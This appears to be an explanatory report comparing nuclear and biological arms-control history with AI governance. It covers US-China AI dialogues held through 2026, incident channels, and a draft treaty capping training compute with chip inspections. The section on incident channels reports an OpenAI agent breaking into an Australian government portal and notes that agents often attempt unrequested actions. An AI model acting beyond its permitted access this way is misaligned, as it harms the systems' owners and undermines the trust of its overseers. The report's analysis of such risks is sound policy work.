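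On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Columbia Journalism School's *1946*). The plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. Verification was not the main obstacle, because inspectors could probably have found the enormous enrichment plants. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb, and he seems to have wanted the bomb more than he feared a race. A more generous American offer might have failed too, but this one gave him little reason to stop.

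### The missile treaties of 1972 and 1987

By the early 1970s each superpower could destroy the other. In May 1972 they signed two agreements. SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each.

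Limiting defences can make sense because they can create a security dilemma. Suppose a country relies on 200 warheads to deter its rival, and the rival builds interceptors that could stop 100 of them. The country can restore its deterrent by adding 100 warheads, which may cost less than the interceptors did. Both countries have then spent more without becoming safer.

In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, angrily rejected this argument when Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, put it to him. Soviet scientists also heard it from Americans at the Pugwash conferences, which Joseph Rotblat had helped to found after leaving the bomb project. By 1972 the Soviet leaders had changed their position. The scientists probably helped persuade them, as did the cost of the interceptors and doubts that they would work.

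Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each country counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the breach until 1989. The treaty survived because one unfinished radar could not change the balance of power.

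SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, so the United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some of the American missiles in Europe could have reached Soviet targets in about ten minutes, leaving leaders almost no time to check whether a warning was false. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, also wanted to spend less on weapons. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with each side's inspectors watching the other. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, and Russian inspectors monitored a plant in Utah.

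The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build wider missile defences, and left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

### Nuclear limits in force at the end of 2026

No treaty now limits how many nuclear weapons the United States or Russia may have. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits a series of treaties with dramatic cuts in both countries' stockpiles since the Cold War. The last of these, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, according to *US Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (Africanews, 2026).

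Russia said it would keep to the expired New START limits as long as the United States did (Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*). But the United States had turned down a Russian offer to extend the limits for a year, and a State Department official denied knowing of any informal deal (*No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits*). The treaty's ban on interfering with spy satellites also ended, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* had warned.

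On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" (Xinhua's *Full text* (2026)). Their statement set out no steps towards limits (the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)). That morning Trump told Fox News that when he raised China's nuclear build-up, the Chinese asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. As with the Baruch Plan eighty years ago, the country that is ahead and the country that is behind disagree about who should move first.

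Several older agreements remain in force, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests anywhere but underground, and bans on putting nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed. None of these limits the size of existing arsenals.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was meant to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more countries. Members without them accept inspections and promise not to acquire any. In return, they get help with nuclear energy and a promise from the five recognised nuclear-armed states to negotiate towards disarmament.

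President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that McNamara named eight likely newcomers: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of the eight built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted the treaty, and Asterisk describes them as tacit partners. Each would have been less safe with a dozen more nuclear powers, some of them allied with its rival. The treaty also protected their position as the leading nuclear powers, which is one reason India objected to it.

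The treaty relies on counting nuclear material. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the uranium and plutonium at sites that governments declare, and treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb. Iraq, which had joined the treaty, hid a weapons programme from the inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA gained wider powers afterwards. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

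It is hard to say how much of the restraint is due to the treaty. Asterisk considers the treaty weak in its early years, because France, China and several countries with active weapons programmes had not joined. Some of the restraint may have come from the United States, which protected Japan and West Germany and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), finds that the American Atoms for Peace programme, which shared peaceful nuclear technology, probably sped up the bomb's spread, although it also produced many of the institutions that now work to prevent that spread.

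### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs as weapons. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. His advisers considered such weapons unreliable, since wind can carry germs back towards the attacker and infected soldiers may fight on for days. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter attacks and had little interest in showing poorer countries a cheaper way to kill large numbers of people.

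The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it and secretly expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a breach but could not prove it, and learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

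Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had stopped, but the convention gave it no way to prove this. A ban without inspections can therefore fail even when one side complies.

Governments later negotiated a draft inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and its defensive research. Even so, no government now openly claims a right to these weapons. Scharre and Lamberth count the ban among the more successful ones, despite the violations.

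### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists have also paused dangerous work voluntarily. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that modified bacteria might escape and cause cancer in people. Paul Berg of Stanford University postponed his own experiment, then led a committee that in July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. Vermeer quotes Berg's later recollection that the pause was "universally observed in academic and industrial research centres".

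In February 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US government later adopted much of this in its guidelines.

No inspectors enforced the pause, but only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and scientists lost little by stopping for seven months. A scientist who secretly broke the pause would also have had to publish the results to gain much from them, whereas an AI company that broke a pause could sell the resulting model without explaining how it was made.

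The pause covered only scientists who worked in the open. While the Soviet delegates were at Asilomar, their government was building up Biopreparat, which went on to use genetic engineering to make germs more dangerous. Chinese regulations and international warnings later failed to stop a Chinese scientist from creating the first babies with edited genes, which he announced in 2018. He received a three-year prison sentence. Vermeer adds that other researchers had known about the work and did not stop it.

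### The conditions that recur

Four conditions help to explain these results.

| Agreement | Can the parties count what it limits? | Did both sides expect to lose from a race? | Was the weapon of doubtful use? | Did verification come with the deal? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Mostly: mines and plants | No | No | Yes, but its timing was disputed | No agreement |
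| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Defences yes, missiles no | Yes, by satellite | Fewer defences, but more warheads |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Partly: other missiles could hit the same targets | Yes, with inspectors | 2,692 missiles destroyed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes: uranium and plutonium | Mostly | No | Yes, at declared sites | Nine nuclear powers today |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | Soviet leaders did not | Soviet leaders disagreed | No | Large secret breach |
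| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | No | Yes: they feared an accident | Unknown | No | Held for seven months in open research |

Six examples are too few to show which condition matters most, and a different selection might suggest a different answer. But the Baruch Plan shows that an offer of inspections is not enough when one side badly wants the weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that one side may pursue a weapon even if the other thinks it has little value. Doubt about a weapon's usefulness seems to be the easiest condition to do without, because the superpowers limited long-range missiles that both considered essential.

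### Counting AI

Chips are the obvious thing for an AI agreement to count. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compares them to enriched uranium, because a developer can't train an advanced model without them. Vermeer thinks nuclear-style controls could suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment. They would work poorly for AI that is cheap to build, and a model is hard to recall once it has been copied.

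SALT I shows why it matters what an agreement limits. After it froze missile launchers, the superpowers added warheads. If an agreement froze chips, developers would work harder on methods that get more out of each chip, as DeepSeek did with R1. The limit would probably have to tighten over time or cover the training of large models as well as the hardware.

Definitions can fail in the same way. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned projectiles filled with poison gas, and in the First World War Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth argue that "no AI" could never be as clear as "no gas", and compare a ban on AI to banning industrialisation in the late nineteenth century. They are more hopeful about complete bans on narrow applications. Rules that allowed submarines and bombers but restricted their targets collapsed in wartime. By that logic, a ban on training models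 above a certain size should hold better than a rule that allows such models but restricts how armies use them.

An agreement would also have to deal with unequal starting points, which the Baruch Plan failed to do. If China and the United States had both frozen their compute in May 2025, the United States would have kept about five times as much. China might ask for a larger share, as it asked for American nuclear cuts. Unequal limits are possible. SALT I allowed the Soviet Union roughly 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054, partly because the Americans were ahead in bombers and multiple warheads.

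### Whether leaders expect to lose

The superpowers had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Vermeer doubts that AI will ever frighten the public in the same way, and finds AI disaster scenarios less detailed and less useful to policymakers than nuclear ones. Trump calls the fear of extinction a hoax and says "whoever wins AI wins", so Washington doesn't currently meet this condition.

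In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence* (2019), Maas argues from nuclear history that organised groups of experts can prompt arms control. Kosygin's change of position on missile defences is the kind of case that supports this. Maas also argues that norms built into institutions can slow a weapon's spread.

Maas's third argument concerns "normal accidents", failures that occur when small faults in a complicated system combine in ways nobody foresaw. He expects many military uses of AI to remain prone to them. If he is right, an army that deploys AI quickly may be endangering itself, which gives it a selfish reason to accept limits. But governments might conclude that they need better engineering rather than a treaty.

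AI as a whole is useful, so no government will give it up the way Nixon gave up germ weapons. But superintelligence that nobody can control would be like a germ that blows back on the attacker, and its owner could not rely on it to win anything. Even so, each government may believe its own engineers can control it, much as Soviet leaders believed they could use germs that Nixon's advisers thought impractical.

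### Whether inspectors could get in

Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI, according to AI Frontiers. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that the comparison is fundamentally flawed. Governments could accept nuclear inspectors because a visit to a power plant revealed little about the rest of their armed forces. AI is used throughout both the economy and the military, and the same model can serve either. To find out what a model is for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms and training data, which would expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

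They instead propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of markets. Such a cartel could make some weapons easier to limit, but it would do little about a civilian company that builds superintelligence in an ordinary data centre.

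Companies' objection to inspections is also weaker when an agreement limits quantity. The United States used satellites to count Soviet missile silos without learning how the missiles worked, and inspectors might be able to count chips without reading the code that runs on them. Whether counting chips would tell inspectors enough about AI work is a technical question. The collapse of the biological inspection talks in 2001 suggests that companies would object anyway.

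### Two readings of the record

On a pessimistic reading, rivals agree only after a long race and a bad scare. The first limits on long-range missiles came 23 years after the first Soviet atomic test. The superpowers agreed to ban most nuclear tests in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war. If AI follows this pattern, the world would need an early accident that frightens leaders but is survivable.

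The optimistic reading is that the superpowers did not have to trust each other to agree on arms limits. Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, notes that rivals reached SALT I, the ABM Treaty and New START despite mistrust and even active conflict. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, argues that seeking limits can itself improve relations, in response to the old joke that countries can agree on arms control only when they no longer need it.

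Hostile governments can make a deal, as the optimists argue, and the Biological Weapons Convention is a good reason to insist on verification when they do. The pessimists are also right that fear usually had to come first, although the recombinant DNA pause began before anyone was known to have been hurt.

Time may be a bigger problem for AI than mistrust. The SALT I talks took two and a half years, the NPT about three, and the INF Treaty six, including a long break. If AGI is two or three years away, a treaty of that kind could come too late even if talks began at once. The biologists arranged their pause in months, but they did not need an agreement between governments that run secret laboratories.

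## The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Their leaders have also made looser statements about keeping people in charge of weapons. These understandings, reached in 2024 and 2026, are not treaties, and the two countries have not agreed to limit how capable AI may become.

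### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in San Francisco that their governments should discuss AI. Officials held the first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans mainly wanted to manage security risks, while the Chinese saw talks on AI, like earlier talks on climate, more as one way to steady the whole relationship. The two governments did not hold a second round under Biden.

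Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, but China had not. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) says the two leaders signed an agreement, but each government announced the commitment in its own account of the meeting.

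Neither country can check whether the other keeps this promise. The promise also doesn't cover AI that only advises. If a president launched missiles because a faulty AI system reported an incoming attack, he would still have made the decision himself.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) calls the planned talks a significant outcome that attracted little attention. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

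Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement. Four months later, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing.

Bessent's protocol would be hard to reconcile with the practice of several Chinese companies, which publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download, including criminals. To keep the strongest models away from criminals, China would have to restrict the publishing that has helped its companies win users abroad. The United States would give up much less, because its leading companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private.

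### Washington, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides held their first AI dialogue there as part of their trade consultations. It was the first official meeting on AI since Geneva. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

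In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. Under Trump the Treasury leads, and the same talks cover AI and tariffs. Senior officials can therefore discuss AI regularly, but a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too.

Both governments published the results of the visit, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical texts. Each provides for a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it an "AI Dialogue". The White House says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026", and the State Council says "in November 2026".

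The dates differ only slightly, but the different names for AI can mislead. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, yet the Chinese text kept the ordinary term. The dialogue covers AI in general. Neither text mentions superintelligence in the usual sense or restricts what companies may build. The dialogue requires officials only to exchange views, not to reach any agreement.

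Trump had made clear that week that he did not want more. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his meeting with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain "always under human control". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

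Officially, China wants global governance of AI. A foreign ministry spokesman, asked whether talks with Washington were enough, said the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July China had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg describes it as a pitch to developing countries to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate. China is behind in chips, so it has good reason to prefer a forum where most members want easier access to technology.

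### What an incident channel does

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and his government began planning a crackdown on AI. But because Australia is an American ally, it had little reason to suspect an attack by the US government.

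Suppose a similar agent broke into a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese investigators would trace the attack to American servers and might conclude that American spies were responsible. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that rivals who distrust each other could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. With a working channel, it might go like this:

1. The company notices what its agent has done, shuts it down and tells the US government.
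2. An American official contacts a Chinese counterpart, explains that nobody ordered the attack, and lists the systems the agent reached.
3. Chinese engineers close the security hole and compare the American account with their own records.
4. Chinese leaders hold off any retaliation until they have the results.

The first step depends on the company. If the company took three months to report the attack, as in the Australian case, Chinese leaders might already have retaliated. The two governments did not require companies to report attacks as part of the channel.

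Chinese officials would also have to believe the message, even though a government that had ordered the attack would probably tell them the same thing. Suppose they initially see a 50 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. They expect American officials to report every real accident, but also to claim an accident after 80 percent of deliberate attacks. Hearing the message should lower their estimate only to 44 percent (0.4/0.9). If the Americans also send detailed logs of what the agent did, which they could convincingly fake after only 10 percent of deliberate attacks, the estimate falls to 9 percent (0.05/0.55).

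A phone call is therefore of little use without evidence to support it, such as logs. But logs may reveal how a model operates and what it can do, which competing companies and states would rather keep secret.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what notifications each side would give the other. If the threshold for reporting is high, officials might stay silent about a break-in that looks minor but frightens the other side. They could be swamped with reports if it is low, because AI agents fairly often attempt things their users did not ask for.

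In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest copying the forum in which American and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. They argue that such forums last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. They also want the channel to exist before a crisis.

The naval forum dates from 1998. China suspended it in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and it resumed in 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. The Chinese government could also show anger by not answering on an AI channel, and it would be most tempted to do so when the channel was needed.

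### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that they thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence, but Trump said "SI", so he may only have meant AI.

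The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention guardrails. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) relays Xinhua's version, in which Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and repeated that AI must stay under human control. Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

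On 20 November Bessent announced a more definite result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions that SI makes" and then to "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. Xinhua's account does not mention a military agreement.

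A government could easily keep such a promise without changing much. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour from a list drawn up by software has 18 seconds for each, so a human is "involved" but has no time to check any of them. A general who approves an operation and then lets the weapons pick their own targets would arguably satisfy Bessent's wording too. Watching where the missiles land would not show an outside observer how much control humans had. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

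It may also add little to existing American policy. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required designers of autonomous weapons to allow human judgment over the use of force. But the Pentagon had spent much of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic, whose limits on the use of Claude ruled out fully autonomous weapons. Bessent's statement gives Anthropic's position some support from inside the administration, though the Pentagon could interpret the word "major" in many ways.

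Competition continued that week. The Commerce Department announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the meeting, and they took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the military understanding, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI in his speech to the summit.

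### What each understanding commits the governments to

| Understanding | Who announced it | What the other side can check | What it leaves untouched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Both governments | Almost nothing | AI that advises leaders, and all other weapons |
| Agreement to hold talks, May 2026 | China, with separate remarks by Bessent | Whether officials meet | The agenda, and everything officials might discuss |
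| Regular dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments, in nearly the same words | Whether officials meet and answer, but not whether they report every incident | Training, chips and military use |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Trump, in an interview | Nothing until someone defines them | Unknown |
| Humans in major military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent, in an interview | Almost nothing | Smaller actions, and how much a person must do |

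None of these comes with inspections or penalties, and either president could drop them at any time. The September agreement is the firmest, because the two countries' texts match and a missed meeting would be a visible failure. The Shenzhen statements sound the most ambitious but are the weakest, because China could ignore them and say that it had never announced them.

A government could keep every promise in the table while training the most powerful model it could afford.

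### Whether the dialogue has met

The September session in New York was the first under Trump, and the governments had promised another no later than November. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent described the dialogue as established but said the two countries were still setting up the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, gives its purpose as preventing misunderstandings and allowing either side to warn the other promptly. It is unclear whether officials held the November session. On trade, Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports China's commerce ministry's announcement that the two countries' new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November.

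Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will probably focus on tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January. The G20 is unlikely to reach an agreement on AI, because the United States has asked the group not to govern the technology. A further announcement by the two countries alone is more plausible, because Washington's objection is to global rules, and both sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could include dates for AI talks.

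### A first step or cover for racing

Most supporters of the talks claim only modest benefits for them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, argues that the two countries can cooperate on safety without trusting each other. Xiao also finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks.

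Werbach thinks both countries have an interest in preventing AI from acting in ways its creators did not intend, just as both superpowers wanted to avoid an accidental nuclear war during the Cold War. But he doubts that either will give up AI that helps it hack its enemies or recruit spies. If he is right, the channel can deal with accidents, but deliberate attacks of the same kind will continue.

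Sceptics in both countries expect the rivalry to continue despite the talks. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), a conservative American assessment of the May summit, concludes that strategic competition has not changed and that future meetings will manage tensions rather than resolve them. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls anyway, according to Asia Times (2026). Washington did tighten its controls, but this does not prove that it feared losing its lead, since a confident government could also want talks as a way to prevent accidents.

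Some arguments for the talks would appeal even to someone who only wanted to win. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials see the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States. This shared motive makes the talks more durable, because both sides gain something even if they agree on nothing, but it also gives each delegation a reason to reveal as little as possible.

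The charge that the talks are meant to hide an AI race fits Trump badly, because a president with that aim would praise guardrails in public, and Trump mostly attacks them. The charge fits Xi somewhat better. Roytburg notes that talk of human control lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party, and Xi also came to Washington wanting looser chip controls. But if China is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy, as Kyle Chan argues, it has less of a race to hide.

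The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, nine years before SALT I limited any missiles, and both superpowers built many more missiles in those years. A channel can come before real limits, but it does not produce them by itself, and a nine-year wait for limits would be very long in AI.

Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. The United States and China have instead started with alerts, which require the least verification, and have not publicly begun on the other two steps.

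## How a halt could be checked or enforced

Neither the United States nor China has a reliable way to check what the other trains in its data centres. People who want to prevent a race to superintelligence have proposed two main answers. One is a treaty that would limit how much compute developers may use for training and let inspectors count the chips. The other is for each country to threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, which would not require a treaty.

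### The draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted such a treaty article by article. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give exact limits and deadlines but describe the numbers as guesses that negotiators would revise. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already adapted parts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention to AI.

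MIRI's draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It has three bands:

| Total compute used in training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports in advance, inspectors must approve |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek used about three times the banned amount of compute to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They therefore chose a compute limit that they believe is safe with 2025 methods, and left some margin for better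 methods. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Governments would have 120 days to find every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would move these chips to declared sites, unless their existing site was suitable, and submit a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

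Most of those factories are in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so the two could hardly sign the same treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, but accepts nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. A developer planning a training run in the middle band would give the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both countries would visit the data centre, and the run could not start without their written approval. They would also check that the developer used only methods from an approved list. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the technical body could order a pause.

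Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe called AI a "dead zone" for arms control because they feared inspections this intrusive. The draft requires supervised, logged access and forbids inspectors to remove data from the site. These rules protect files better than ideas, since an expert can remember a training method after reading it. But the inspectors would be reading the code of fairly small models built with approved methods, so they would learn less than from visiting OpenAI today.

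### Finding hidden chips

Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s would be very hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that anything below 100 could be quite difficult to find. Besides satellites, they would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Some of these methods would work better in the United States than in China, where a technician who talked to foreign inspectors might go to prison.

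The treaty could work despite some cheating. By the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden site with 1,000 of them could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days, but it would need 32 years for a training run 1,000 times larger than that. Even with 10,000 chips, that run would take more than three years, and inspectors would have a decent chance of finding the site in that time.

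Future chips might make inspections easier by reporting their own use. Anthony Aguirre's plan, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), depends on hardware that sends its computing totals directly to an international agency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until such chips exist, they want inspectors to have continuous physical access.

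### After a breach

If American analysts noticed that an undeclared building in western China was drawing enough electricity for 20,000 chips, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection, which is one the host has not offered. The Executive Council approves these inspections and decides by consensus, so China could block this one unless the detailed rules made an exception. The Americans would still learn something from a refusal, and the draft protects their right to keep watching with satellites and other intelligence.

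If they remained convinced, the two countries would go through a dispute process meant to prevent hasty retaliation. Diplomatic pressure and sanctions would come next. Finally, members could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" to disrupt the forbidden work, which they might do by disabling the chips. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and the same measures if they tried to build superintelligence.

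Sanctions might work against a small country but would be much weaker against China or the United States, and no court could compel either to comply. Each would keep to the treaty mainly because it expected the other to respond to a violation by resuming training or attacking the project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that gathering chips at known sites makes them easier to disable and so makes the threat more credible. Enforcing the treaty therefore requires a version of the second proposal.

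### How a compute limit wears away

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. The amount needed has fallen by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate in MIRI's draft. At that rate, a fixed limit would after one year allow models that needed three times as much compute as the limit when it was set. The multiple would be nine after two years and 27 after three.

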